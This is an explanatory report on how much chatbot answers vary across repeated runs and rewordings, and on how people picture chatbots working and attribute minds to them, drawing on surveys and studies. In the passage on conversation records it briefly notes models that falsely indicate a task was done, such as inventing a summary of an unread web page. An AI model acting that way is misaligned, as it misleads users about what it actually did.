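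Total scores tend to hide variation in individual answers, because gains on some questions cancel losses on others. *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026) tested models on Scrum, a method of organising software projects. Five runs of the whole question set gave totals with a standard deviation of only 0.1 to 0.6 percentage points, but individual answers can change more than this suggests. Suppose a model takes a 200-question test, has an even chance of getting 20 of the questions right on each run, and always answers the rest the same way. Its total will have a standard deviation of about 1 percentage point, but any two runs will disagree on about ten questions.

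In programming, two different answers can both be right. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) describes three runs in which GPT-5 wrote test cases for 43 software requirements. GPT-5's success rate was close to 96% each time. For 33 of the requirements, it produced the same number of valid test cases in every run, though not necessarily the same ones.

### Questions on which judges disagreed

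Variation in the conclusion is harder to assess when experts disagree about the right answer. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) collected 500 federal appeals in which the judges had split over who should win. They had a language model condense each case to three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side, with the names changed so that the tested models would be less likely to recognise the case. They then asked three models each question 20 times at temperature 0.

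Claude 3.5 changed its choice of winner at least once on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. OpenAI's reasoning model o1, which allowed only a temperature of 1, did so on 14 of the 50 questions it received. A question counted as unstable if even one answer out of 20 differed, and GPT-4o and Gemini were nearly unanimous on many of their unstable questions. All of these models date from 2024, and the gap between Claude and the other two is too large for a single figure to describe "chatbots" in general. The models were mostly unstable on different questions. Only 24 questions were unstable for all three, although that is about twice the 12 or so expected by chance.

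A legal expert read pairs of answers in which the same model had picked opposite winners, and found none of the analysis unsound. The answers gave different weight to the competing arguments. One case depended on whether a limit on commercial speech went further than necessary, and the models' answers were yes in some runs and no in others. A lawyer who read only one answer would have found no mistake to suggest that another run might favour the other side.

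The models matched the courts' decisions between 46% and 54% of the time, close to what a coin toss would achieve. Yet any two models agreed on 70% to 79% of answers, whereas independent coin tosses would agree on about 50%. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme suggest that the summaries may have favoured one side in some questions, or that similar training gives the models similar leanings. In either case, a second model's agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is right than it appears to be.

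Answers to moral dilemmas also stay the same in some cases and vary in others. In *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026), four models made the same choice in all 100 runs on only 52.4% of the cases.

### Lists and summaries

Much everyday use of chatbots involves requests for a list or a summary, where there are many acceptable answers. Bagal, Ganta and Chellingi (2026), in *Same Feedback, Different Answer*, gave eight recent models the same 100 pieces of customer feedback and asked for the main reasons customers wrote in, their main complaints and their most wanted features. Each model answered each question ten times. The researchers measured how much the set of themes changed between two runs with this formula:

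churn = 1 − 2M / (K₁ + K₂)

K₁ and K₂ are the numbers of themes in the two answers, and M is the number that appear in both. If two lists of five share two themes, the churn is 1 − 4/10, or 0.6. Claude Fable 5 had the lowest average churn of the eight models, at 0.62. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 0.71 and Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 0.88. A manager who ran the same report twice would typically have found more than half of the themes replaced.

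These figures depend on how similar two theme names must be to count as the same theme. Bagal and colleagues compared the names using sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. They counted two names as a match if their similarity was at least 0.82 out of a maximum of 1. In a second test with Fable, the churn was 0.55 at that threshold, 0.36 at a looser one and 0.81 at a stricter one, so some of the apparent churn is probably due to differences in wording. The researchers also had a reason to look for instability, since they were promoting their own system in the paper, which sorts feedback into themes fixed in advance.

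Dalla Pria, Nelson and Ivanek (2026) seem to have found the opposite in *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash*. They asked the two models 15 questions about bird flu, 30 times each, and reported an average similarity in meaning of 0.93 to 0.97. Part of the contrast comes from the scale. They converted each similarity s to (s + 1)/2, so two texts with a similarity of zero would score 0.5, and a score of 0.93 corresponds to an ordinary similarity of 0.86. The scores are also based on embeddings, which depend strongly on a text's topic. "H5N1 can pass to a baby through breast milk" and "H5N1 cannot pass to a baby through breast milk" have opposite conclusions but are otherwise almost identical, so they may not get a low score. The result is good evidence that the answers had similar content each time, but weaker evidence that they never contradicted one another.

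How much the answers vary also depends on the type of question. *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* (2026) asked a DeepSeek model 44 questions about one scientific paper in eight separate runs. The average similarity was 0.92 for factual items, such as the publication reference, and 0.66 overall.

Chatbots rarely repeat the same list of recommendations, but some names can appear in most of their lists. Rand Fishkin of the company SparkToro and Patrick O'Donnell of Gumshoe.ai, a start-up that tracks AI answers, recruited 600 volunteers to put 12 requests for recommendations to ChatGPT, Claude and Google's AI search. They ran each request 60 to 100 times per platform in late 2025, according to Search Engine Journal. Search Engine Land's *AI recommendation lists repeat less than 1% of the time* reports that two answers to the same request named the same set of brands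 less than 1 time in 100, and in the same order about 1 time in 1,000. Yet in some categories, such as hospitals, certain names appeared in 60% to 90% of the answers.

These findings are compatible. Suppose there are ten brands, and each has a 75% chance of appearing in any answer, independent of the others. Two answers will both include or both omit a given brand 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²), but they will match on all ten only 0.9% of the time. A company would learn very little from checking its place in one list but quite a lot from counting its appearances over 100 lists.

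### Rewording and formatting

Repeated-run studies keep the prompt fixed, but people rarely phrase a question in exactly the same way. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the formatting of prompts that contained a few worked examples, without changing their meaning. The accuracy of one open model, LLaMA-2-13B, varied by up to 76 percentage points. The effect persisted with larger models, more examples and training to follow instructions. A format that helped one model often did little for another, so testing two models with the same arbitrary format could favour one by accident.

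That is the largest effect they found, on a model from 2023. The later test by Meincke and colleagues found milder effects overall, but the same sensitivity on single questions. They began the prompt with either "Please answer the following question" or "I order you to answer the following question". GPT-4o's success rate was 61 percentage points higher with the polite version on one science question, and 63 points lower on another. These were the extremes among 198 questions, but differences that large over 100 runs each are not chance. Across the whole set the differences cancelled out, and neither version was reliably better. Someone who tried both on a single question could easily have formed a firm but mistaken rule about politeness.

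Removing the instruction on how to lay out the answer had a more general effect. GPT-4o's pass rate fell by 8.6 percentage points at the strictest standard, but by only 1 or 2 points at the majority standard, a drop small enough to be chance. The instruction seems to have made GPT-4o more consistent on questions it could already answer, without helping it answer many more.

Dalla Pria and colleagues also rewrote each bird-flu question in five ways, for example by asking the model to think step by step or to start from a prior belief and update it. GPT-5's answers appeared to agree more across these versions than across repeats of a single prompt, probably because the researchers measured agreement differently in the two cases. They compared individual answers for the repeats, but averaged the 30 answers to each version before comparing versions, which removes most of the random variation.

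Fishkin and O'Donnell's study gives more direct evidence that a request can get similar answers when it is reworded. Volunteers who wanted headphones wrote hundreds of very different prompts, and most of the answers still included leading brands such as Bose, Sony, Apple and Sennheiser. The brands changed when the purpose changed, for instance from gaming to podcasting.

### The same ideas in different words

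Chatbots often give similar answers even when a request leaves room for a wide range of ideas. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 100 open-ended requests that people had made to chatbots and ran each one 50 times on each of 25 models, with settings that allow plenty of randomness. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two models from the Qwen family produced the same motto for a self-help page, word for word: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

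The paper's best-known example is the request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues describe two groups of answers, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the test with 15 newer models and used a language model to label what each answer compared time to. Both the new and the original answers concentrated on one metaphor, with a long tail of others. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 new answers and in 90.2% of 2,150 answers from the original project. A weaver appeared in 13.6% and 3.3%, and was one of many less common comparisons, along with thieves, glaciers and candles.

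Schaeffer and colleagues have a stronger objection to the similarity scores. Jiang and colleagues compared them with the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, which is between 0.1 and 0.2. Any two sensible answers to the same request will score higher than that, because they share a topic and a format. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore looked at pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, and found that 20% to 32% of these pairs also scored above 0.8. The original answers scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains, but much less than the first comparison suggests. The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* describes the unrelated answers as a reference for the scale, not as a matched baseline.

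Neither paper shows that people's answers would vary more. The river is one of the oldest metaphors for time, and a crowd of human writers might use it just as often. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with crowdsourced writers, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. Answers about time were also among the least varied across the 12 topics they tested.

*CogGym* (2026) compares the spread of models' answers with the spread among people, though for judgements on a response scale and not for creative writing. When researchers sampled models repeatedly at temperature 1, the spread of GPT-5.2's answers was 72% of the human spread, compared with 38% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 14% for the open model Gemma 4 and 10% for Claude Opus. Ten answers from one model may match the average person's view quite well and still greatly understate how much people disagree, which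 matters for Judge Newsom's comparison of a chatbot with a street survey.

A chatbot's answers can vary a lot in wording but little in ideas because the model samples tokens, and many sequences of tokens express the same idea. Suppose a model has an 85% chance of comparing time to a river, divided equally among 1,000 ways of phrasing the comparison. Two runs will both use the river about 72% of the time (0.85²), but they will use the same river sentence only about 0.07% of the time.

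Researchers have not settled why different companies' models favour the same ideas. Jiang and colleagues mention three possible causes: shared training data, training on text that other models wrote, and the later training that shapes a model's behaviour. The prompt also affects how narrow the answers are. When Schaeffer and colleagues told the models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, the most common idea's share of the classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%, averaged over the 12 topics. The effective number of different ideas did not rise significantly, so the rewording spread the answers more evenly without clearly adding new ideas.

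A user who sees only one answer can't tell that the wording varies from run to run while the ideas stay much the same. Noticing the change in wording takes at least a second run, and noticing the repeated ideas takes many runs or a look at other people's answers. Someone who asks for a metaphor for a retirement speech and gets a river may find it apt and even original, but an editor who reads 50 such speeches would see the pattern at once. Asking for another metaphor in the same chat is likely to mislead the user, because the river is now in the chatbot's context and the request is for something different. The user gets a thief or a candle and concludes that the chatbot has a wide range, even though most of the other people who asked the same question also got a river first.

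## What do people think happens when a chatbot answers?

A person who gets two different answers to one question will explain the difference with whatever picture they already have of how a chatbot works. In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, and Tavern Research, a polling firm, gave 2,301 US adults four such pictures and asked which was right. The institute wrote mainly about attitudes to AI, but it released the full dataset, and the education researcher Punya Mishra used it to see how well people understood the technology. *How do people think AI works?* (2026), Mishra's post on the results, gives these shares:

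| What the AI is doing when it answers | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Looking up the exact answer in a database | 45% |
| Guessing what words should come next, from learned patterns | 28% |
| Following a script of prewritten responses | 21% |
| Relaying an answer that a human writes in the background | 6% |

Mishra counts only word prediction as correct. Regular users of AI did no better than everyone else, with 27% choosing word prediction and 44% choosing the database. The survey's margin of error is 3.2 points, so the differences between the two groups are not meaningful. Using a chatbot does not seem to teach people how it produces an answer.

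People did not choose at random, since more than seven times as many picked the database as picked the hidden human. Still, the 28% is barely above the roughly 25% that each option would have got by chance. Some of the 45% who picked the database may have believed it for years, while others may have been considering the question for the first time and chosen the option that sounded most like a computer. The four shares add up to 100%, so nobody was counted as not knowing.

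People did somewhat better on how AI learns to write. Of the respondents, 39% chose the correct answer, that it read huge amounts of text, while 33% thought that programmers wrote rules for it and 23% that people typed in answers to millions of questions. Frequent users and college graduates were right more often on this question. At least 11% of the sample must have known about the reading but still chosen a wrong option for what happens when somebody asks a question. It is easy to hold both beliefs, because a person who hears that an AI has read much of the internet may assume that it kept a copy.

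Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026*, a survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026, measured awareness and confidence but not beliefs about how chatbots produce answers. Almost everyone (96%) had heard at least a little about AI. About half of adults used chatbots, and more than a third of those users were extremely or very confident in their ability to use them. People can be confident that they can get something useful from a chatbot without knowing how it works.

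### Answers in people's own words

A list of options supplies a picture to people who may not have one. Aji, Amriani and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of AI Misconception and Adoption Among Indonesian K-12 Teachers*, avoided this by asking 132 schoolteachers to explain what ChatGPT does between receiving an instruction and giving an answer. They discarded two teachers' responses as AI-generated and sorted the other 130 by theme:

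- 69.2% more or less restated the question, for example by writing that ChatGPT processes the instruction and produces text.
- 21.5% described a search of the internet or a database.
- 4.6% used technical terms, though often without explaining much.
- 4.6% wrote about ChatGPT adapting to the user's habits.

In the American survey, 72% chose a mechanism that Mishra counts as wrong, while most of the Indonesian teachers gave no mechanism. The form of the question probably explains much of this difference. It can't explain all of it, because the groups also differ in country and occupation, and Aji and colleagues recruited through their own professional networks. A vague reply is also weak evidence of ignorance, since people filling in a long survey may not write down everything they know.

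The Center for News, Technology & Innovation (CNTI), a research organisation, interviewed people in the US and India who use chatbots at least once a week and follow the news. It held about 18 interviews in each country and then added more, according to CNTI's *About This Study*. Interviewees shared their screens and thought aloud as they used a chatbot. CNTI's *Where Information Comes From* reports that they had no clear vocabulary for what a chatbot does and used human verbs such as "read" and "think". Some meant these verbs only as shorthand. Others took them more literally and assumed that a chatbot had read and understood the pages it linked to, so its answer matched them. One Indian interviewee called chatbots "nothing but a library", which is close to the idea of a chatbot as a database.

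Li, Kim and Lou (2026), in *Into the black box*, used focus groups to study where folk theories about chatbots come from. Participants had theories about a chatbot's sources and mechanism, its characteristics, and what they could expect from it. They formed these theories by interpreting terms such as "machine learning", by trying chatbots out, and by comparing them with familiar objects. Each method can mislead people. The word "learning" may suggest that the model is learning from the present conversation. Trying a chatbot out is unreliable when its answers vary by chance, and comparing it with a search engine suggests that the answer already exists somewhere.

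People also use chatbots in different ways. In nine focus groups with 24 American middle school students, Belghith, Mahdavi Goloujeh and colleagues saw some students test ChatGPT, some socialise with it and some use it to explore a subject. A child who tests it with trick questions will see more of its mistakes than a child who chats with it about music.

### How researchers elicit a mental model

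Researchers can't observe a mental model directly, so they infer it from what a person says or does. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2027), in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, a workshop proposal, group the methods into four families. Researchers can ask questions, in interviews or on paper. They can let participants lead, by thinking aloud or explaining the system back to the researcher. They can give people comprehension scales or ask them to predict what the system will do. They can also have people make something, such as a drawing or a sorted pile of cards.

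In *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 people and asked them to book a New York hotel through ChatGPT, which used an Expedia plugin, and through Gemini, which used Google's own hotel search. Participants stopped just before submitting the booking and drew where they thought their information had gone. The researchers found four mental models, which differed in the role people gave the chatbot. In one, "Representation", the chatbot stands for the company that made it. Participants' mental models of ChatGPT with outside plugins were simpler and more uniform than those of Gemini with Google's services.

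In the pilot, people typed their own prompts and kept getting inconsistent responses, including failed bookings. Wang and colleagues therefore gave everyone prompts that had produced fairly consistent results in testing, and used a screenshot to show a successful booking. This made sense for a study of data flow, but it removed most of the variation that people see when they use a chatbot at home, so the drawings can't show how people would have explained that variation.

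*GenAI-101* (Rismanchian, Babar and Doroudi, 2025) tested how accurately students predict what chatbots can do. The researchers gave 568 US undergraduates 14 multiple-choice questions about generative AI and asked them to rate how likely a chatbot was to succeed at each of 17 tasks, such as naming the current president's birthplace. They then ran each task five times on each of the main chatbots of the time to measure how often the chatbots succeeded. The students tended to overestimate the chatbots. Those who knew more about generative AI estimated more accurately, though their knowledge may not have been the cause.

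This method is strong because it compares a belief with the chatbot's measured behaviour, but the measurements go out of date. The researchers used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and an early Gemini, and deliberately included mathematics and counting tasks that were known to be hard for such models. A student who expected success on these tasks was overestimating those models but might be right about a current one. Five runs also give only a rough estimate of the success rate, since a chatbot that succeeds 80% of the time has about a one in three chance of getting all five right.

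Researchers can also study records of real conversations, as in *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025). A person who asks for something the model can't do probably believes that it can. It is harder to tell whether they still believe this afterwards, because a user may end a conversation satisfied or give up. Some replies falsely indicate that the model has done the task. If a model without web access invents a summary of a linked page, the user has little reason to doubt that it read the page.

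*Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy, 2026) reviews 88 studies that elicited people's mental models of AI systems. It found that researchers chose their methods based more on the type of system and the habits of their research community than on any theory of what a mental model is. The review distinguishes functional models, which describe how a system behaves, from structural models, which describe how it works inside. Some studies also look for analogies people draw or human traits they attribute to the system.

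These differences make results hard to compare. Someone who has used ChatGPT for a year without wondering how it works might tick the database on a fixed list, write that ChatGPT processes the request when asked an open question, and say in an interview that it thinks. In a prediction test, the same person might correctly expect a second answer to have different wording. Depending on the method, researchers could report a misconception, a vague understanding, anthropomorphism or accurate knowledge.

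### Lin's four distinctions

Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, argues that common mistakes about these systems start from something true and then merge things that ought to be kept apart. The article presents an argument and no new data. Its "folk theories" include the slogans of experts, such as "just autocomplete", as well as the guesses of ordinary users. Lin separates four pairs or groups:

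- Training and the deployed system. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. The chatbot that people use has had further training, and it comes with instructions, filters and often tools.
- The learned distribution and a single sample. The distribution is the whole set of probabilities that the model gives to possible continuations. A sample is one answer drawn from it.
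- Three kinds of memory, namely what the weights hold from training, what is in the current context, and what the product stores outside the model.
- Competence and agency. Doing a task well does not establish that a system has beliefs, desires or intentions, a question for the next section.

The six misconceptions are that a model is only a next-token predictor, that it produces the average of the internet, that it just repeats its training data, that it remembers everything about a user (or nothing), that its later training is a removable filter over a neutral core, and that it thinks like a human (or understands nothing). Most outputs recombine patterns from many sources, but the idea that a model repeats its training data has some truth in it, since Llama 3.1 can reproduce the opening of *Harry Potter*.

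For repeated questions, the difference between a distribution and a sample matters most. Suppose a chatbot answers a question about a tenancy rule with "yes" in 80% of runs and "no" in 20%. Two tenants asking separately will get opposite answers 32% of the time. If they compare answers, each may say "the chatbot told me so", although each has only one sample from the same distribution. Neither can work out the 80% from a single reply. The database picture leaves out this distinction, because a database entry holds one answer and everyone who looks it up should find the same one.

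Lin uses the same distinction to argue that bland answers are not inevitable. Lin's view is that a model learns rare patterns as well as common ones, and that the blandness usually comes from product choices such as a low temperature, cautious instructions and further training. The point about temperature is weak, since Jiang and colleagues asked for metaphors for time with plenty of randomness and still got mostly rivers. Much of the sameness therefore seems to be in the distribution itself, possibly because of further training, as Lin also suggests.

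### Was the survey's correct answer right?

Word prediction is the best of the four Searchlight options for a chatbot that answers without tools. But many chatbots can also look things up on the web before the model generates an answer. Lin cites a test of factual questions, FreshQA, on which retrieval raised GPT-4's accuracy by between 32.6% and 49.0%.

"Looking up the exact answer in a database" is still a poor description of a web search, because the retrieved pages may not contain the exact answer and the model can misstate what they do contain. But a respondent who had watched a chatbot search the web might reasonably have found it closer than "guessing". The survey can't distinguish these people from those who think a finished answer to every question is already stored. The same problem arises when Aji and colleagues classify 21.5% of teachers as misinformed because they wrote about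 retrieval. The teacher who described a search of ChatGPT's own "data center" probably was misinformed, but a teacher who wrote that it searches the internet may have been reporting what the screen showed.

Even the less popular options are partly true. Lin describes filters in the official app for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, that could interrupt or overwrite its responses on politically sensitive topics, so users of the app might see something close to a script. People also help shape chatbots' replies in advance, though they do not write them live. After pretraining, companies train models on selected pairs of instructions and responses, and on people's preferences between answers. The 23% who thought that AI learns to write from answers that people typed in were wrong about the main source of its training, but example answers do play a part.

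Word prediction also only partly explains how a chatbot answers. A model fresh from pretraining might follow the question "What is the capital of France?" with more quiz questions, since such questions often come in lists. Further training makes an answer more likely. A model can also write a command to a tool, and the result is then added to the text the model is working from. GeneGPT, a system that gave a language model access to genetics databases, scored 0.83 on a genomics test, while models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44.

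"Guessing" may also lead people to expect too little. AlphaEvolve uses a language model to propose solutions by next-token prediction, and a program to score them so that the good ones can be kept. It improved on the best known solutions to several of 67 mathematical problems. CNTI makes a similar mistake when it tells readers that chatbots answer from patterns and algorithms and not from reasoning. Knowing how a model picks tokens is not enough to determine which tasks it can do, and Lin counts multistep reasoning among the things that current models can do within limits.

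The survey's correct answer also leaves out the random choice. Someone could know that a chatbot predicts words and still expect the same prediction every time. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them* (2025) includes a test question with the same omission. The best available answer about how models generate text is that they repeatedly predict "the next most likely word". Taken literally, that describes greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable word. A separate question in the same set asks whether models do this or pick from among the most probable words, and only the answer to that question would show whether someone expects variation.

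### What each picture leads people to expect

Each picture has consequences for what should happen when somebody repeats a question, when an answer is wrong, and when a new conversation begins. People may not work these out, or may hold two pictures at once, but a person who reasoned consistently would expect roughly the following:

| Picture | The same question again | A wrong answer | Earlier conversations |
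|---|---|---|---|
| Database or script | The same answer | Somebody stored the wrong thing | No effect |
| Web search | The same answer until the pages change | A source is wrong or out of date | Little effect |
| A human writer | The same view in other words | A lapse that a correction will fix | Remembered |
| Always the likeliest word | The same answer | The learned patterns were misleading | No effect |
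| Sampling inside a product | Different words and sometimes a different conclusion | Can happen without a wrong source, and may not recur | An effect only if the product brings them into the context |

A little direct evidence suggests that people expect a chatbot to repeat its answers. In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust* (2025), five participants worked on a logic puzzle with interfaces that could show several of a model's answers at once. One was surprised that the answers disagreed about 70% of the time. Five people are far too few to show how common that expectation is. Someone who thinks a chatbot looks up its answers in a database could easily explain different answers on different days by assuming that somebody had updated the entry in between. Seeing several answers side by side rules that explanation out.

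CNTI's interviewees often worried that a chatbot was using old or partial information, as one would expect if they pictured it as a database or search engine. One had asked for a football schedule and received the previous year's. Interviewees usually responded with a more specific prompt, which is sensible when the problem is an outdated page. But people who picture a chatbot this way have little reason to expect answers that have no source. In *Mata v. Avianca*, an American lawsuit that Lin mentions, the court found citations to cases that did not exist. Updating a database would not have corrected these citations, because they had never been stored in one.

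Mishra concludes that about half the public does not know that AI can make things up, based on a question about the word "hallucination". Of those asked, 51% understood the word, 21% thought it meant that the AI creates images in its mind, and 18% thought it meant that too many questions had overwhelmed the AI. The question tests vocabulary as much as understanding. Well over half of CNTI's interviewees recalled getting inaccurate information from a chatbot, and people can learn from such experiences that chatbots make mistakes without learning the technical term. That may be why users did no better on the question than non-users (49% against 52%).

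Experience may affect how people interpret a strange reply. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) summarises work by Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro on nonsensical answers. People with a background in computer science or long experience of language models treated such answers as errors and carried on. Novices were more likely to think the model had produced them of its own accord, and found them uncanny.

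Beliefs about memory vary especially widely, and Lin's three kinds help to sort them. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025), some participants thought that a chatbot remembers only within one chat window. Others thought of its memory as an extension of the training data or as an active process, and many admitted that they did not know. The first group is right about the context, which starts afresh with each new chat. Their belief also led them to open a new chat when the old one was stuck on a bad instruction, which is a useful habit.

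But that belief is wrong for products that save notes. According to *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), ChatGPT's memory can hold plain facts as well as entries about a user's state of mind, such as a fear of failure over major career decisions. Saving these notes does not change the model's weights. Companies may also keep logs and use them to train later models, but this does not affect the answer a user gets a minute later.

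The saved notes matter to anyone who repeats a question as a check. Suppose a person with that note asks whether to accept a risky job, gets a cautious reply, and opens a new chat to see if the advice changes. If the product adds the note both times, the second reply may well be cautious too. The person could take the agreement as confirmation, even though both replies depended on the same note.

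## Why do people see intentions in a chatbot?

People saw minds in conversational programs long before language models existed. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published ELIZA, a program that found keywords in a typed sentence and used fixed rules to turn the sentence into a reply. In its best-known role, it imitated a psychotherapist. If somebody mentioned their mother, ELIZA might produce "Tell me more about your family", although it contained no information about families. It rotated through several replies for each keyword, so repeating a sentence could produce a different reply without any randomness.

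Weizenbaum later wrote that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, tried it and soon asked him to leave the room. He concluded that a short exposure could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". The story does not show that she was deluded, since people also want privacy when they write in a diary, without thinking that the diary understands them. But she treated the program as she might have treated a confidant, even though she knew who had written it.

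### Social behaviour without belief

In the 1990s Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass, communication researchers at Stanford University, argued that such behaviour is normal and doesn't require a false belief. In one experiment from this line of work, people finished a task on a computer and then rated its performance. They gave higher ratings when the same computer asked for them than when a different one did, much as people soften criticism when they give it face to face. Yet they denied that they would ever be polite to a computer. According to the summary in *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT*, the theory is that people apply social rules to computers without deciding to.

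The theory predicts social behaviour even from people who know they are using a machine, so saying "please" to a chatbot is poor evidence that somebody thinks it has feelings.

The same paper gives a possible example from real use. In 10,536 messages from the ChatGPT histories of 36 undergraduates, apologies from ChatGPT were a better predictor of more use the following week than any successful task. The paper suggests that students responded to an apology as they would to a person who admits a mistake. But ChatGPT mostly apologises after someone points out an error, and students who bother to do that may be the ones who would have returned anyway.

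### Knowledge, prediction and company

Reeves and Nass explain why nearly everyone responds socially to machines, but not why some people do it much more than others. Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007) proposed that how much people anthropomorphize a thing depends on what they know, how much they want to predict the thing's behavior, and how much they lack company.

People know more about humans than about anything else, and they apply this knowledge to other things when it seems to fit. It seems to fit chatbots unusually well because, until recently, anything that could hold a fluent conversation was a person who had reasons for what they said and remembered saying it. This theory predicts that people will rely on their knowledge of humans more when a chatbot has human-like features, and less when they have another explanation for its behavior.

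People also want to understand, predict and control their surroundings, which psychologists call effectance motivation. Waytz's chapter *Making meaning by seeing human* describes it as a major cause of anthropomorphism. Someone who can't see why a machine behaves as it does can explain it by deciding that the machine doesn't like them. In one of Waytz's studies, reported in Live Science's *The Real Reason We Dress Pets Like People*, some people wrote essays describing everyday objects as if they were human, while others described them as objects. The first group later said they understood the objects better. This result explains why the habit is satisfying, but it doesn't show that the habit helps people predict objects correctly.

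Finally, people who lack social connection are more likely to treat something that isn't human as a companion. A chatbot may therefore seem more like a person to someone lonely who writes to it about a divorce than to someone who uses it to reformat a table, even if both use the same model and settings.

### What the design adds

Designers can make a chatbot seem more or less human. Ferrario, Vinay and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives on Anthropomorphising*, list the usual cues: the pronoun "I", verbs such as "think" and "understand", statements of feeling, personas, emojis, names, voices and avatars. The error message "I'm sorry, I couldn't save your file" suggests a speaker in a way that "File not saved" does not. A name lets users attribute many separate conversations to one character. Memory probably adds to this, because a chatbot that brings up last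 week's job interview resembles a friend who cared enough to remember it.

Ferrario and colleagues cite a 2025 meta-analysis of experiments with text-based chatbots, which found that human-like cues had a small positive effect on people's social responses on average. The size of the effect depended on the type of cue and the task.

Expressions of self-doubt and emotion seem to shape people's impressions of a chatbot more than displays of knowledge do. *AI models as consciousness attributors* describes an earlier survey in which people read a language model's dialogue and judged how conscious it seemed, based mainly on whether it reflected on its own thinking and expressed emotion. The same cue raised some people's ratings and lowered others', perhaps because an emotional reply can seem either sincere or fake. According to *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals*, even "I might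 be wrong" can increase the impression of inner experience. Designers who add that phrase to make people more careful with an answer may therefore strengthen this impression unintentionally.

The largest experiment on these cues is reported in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025). In it, 2,400 people in six countries chatted with GPT-4o for about four minutes on everyday topics such as food. The researchers told them plainly that it was an AI, and varied two sets of features separately. The first set was mostly about presentation. It gave the chatbot a human emoji and a local first name (Alex in English) instead of a robot emoji, an informal tone, and replies of uneven speed and length. The second set made the chatbot more sociable, with a warm, empathetic manner and more follow-up questions.

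A name and a friendly manner can make a chatbot seem more like a person without convincing people that it has experiences. On a five-point scale from machine-like to human-like, each set of changes alone raised the average rating by about 0.2 points, and the two together raised it by 0.39. The changes had no significant effect on how intelligent, competent or conscious people thought the chatbot was.

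The full set of human-like design changes had a clear effect on the human-like rating in Brazil, Germany and the United States, but not in Egypt, India or Japan. These results are weaker than the claim in the paper's abstract that the design increased anthropomorphism in all the countries sampled. Each version of the chatbot had only about 100 users per country, so the experiment could easily have missed a small effect.

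### How many people see a mind?

In *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models*, Colombatto and Fleming (2024) asked 300 US adults whether ChatGPT could have subjective experiences, such as feelings and sensations. People answered with a number from 1, meaning that ChatGPT clearly has no such experiences, to 100, meaning that it clearly does, and 67% chose a number above 1.

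The 67% would include somebody who answered 5 out of 100, which is closer to doubt than to belief. The figure therefore doesn't support the opening claim of Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'*, that most people believe these models have conscious experiences "just like humans". *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) gives a better idea of how strong these views are. It reports a follow-up with 410 people in the summer of 2024. The median rating was 6, so at least half the sample gave ChatGPT 6 points or fewer. A minority with high ratings pulled the average up to 21.5.

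Participants in the follow-up also rated ChatGPT on 20 mental states. Abilities such as reasoning, planning and deciding averaged 59 out of 100, whereas feelings such as happiness, fear and guilt averaged 12. Most people seem to picture ChatGPT as something that thinks to some extent but feels little or nothing.

Intentions are harder to classify because the results depend on the wording. In the follow-up, "planning", "choosing" and "deciding" grouped with the intellectual abilities that people readily granted. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* used a seven-point scale and found that ratings of "having intentions" followed the same pattern as ratings of feelings, free will and self-awareness. That group averaged 1.75, compared with 4.60 for the cognitive abilities. Someone may agree that a chatbot decided to leave out a paragraph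 but deny that it intended anything.

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found much higher figures in a separate survey of 1,100 people in ten countries, who had just chatted with GPT-4o. Among the participants, 75% rated the chatbot as conscious, 78% as empathetic and 90% as intelligent. The researchers also asked them to describe in their own words what had made the chatbot seem human or not. About 32% mentioned how the conversation flowed and 22.5% how fast it replied, but fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness.

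The researchers suggest that asking people about consciousness may prompt them to attribute it to a chatbot. The word is also ambiguous. Somebody may call a chatbot "conscious" because it kept track of what they said, whereas Colombatto and Fleming asked specifically about experience. We should therefore not read the 75% as the share of people who think a chatbot can suffer.

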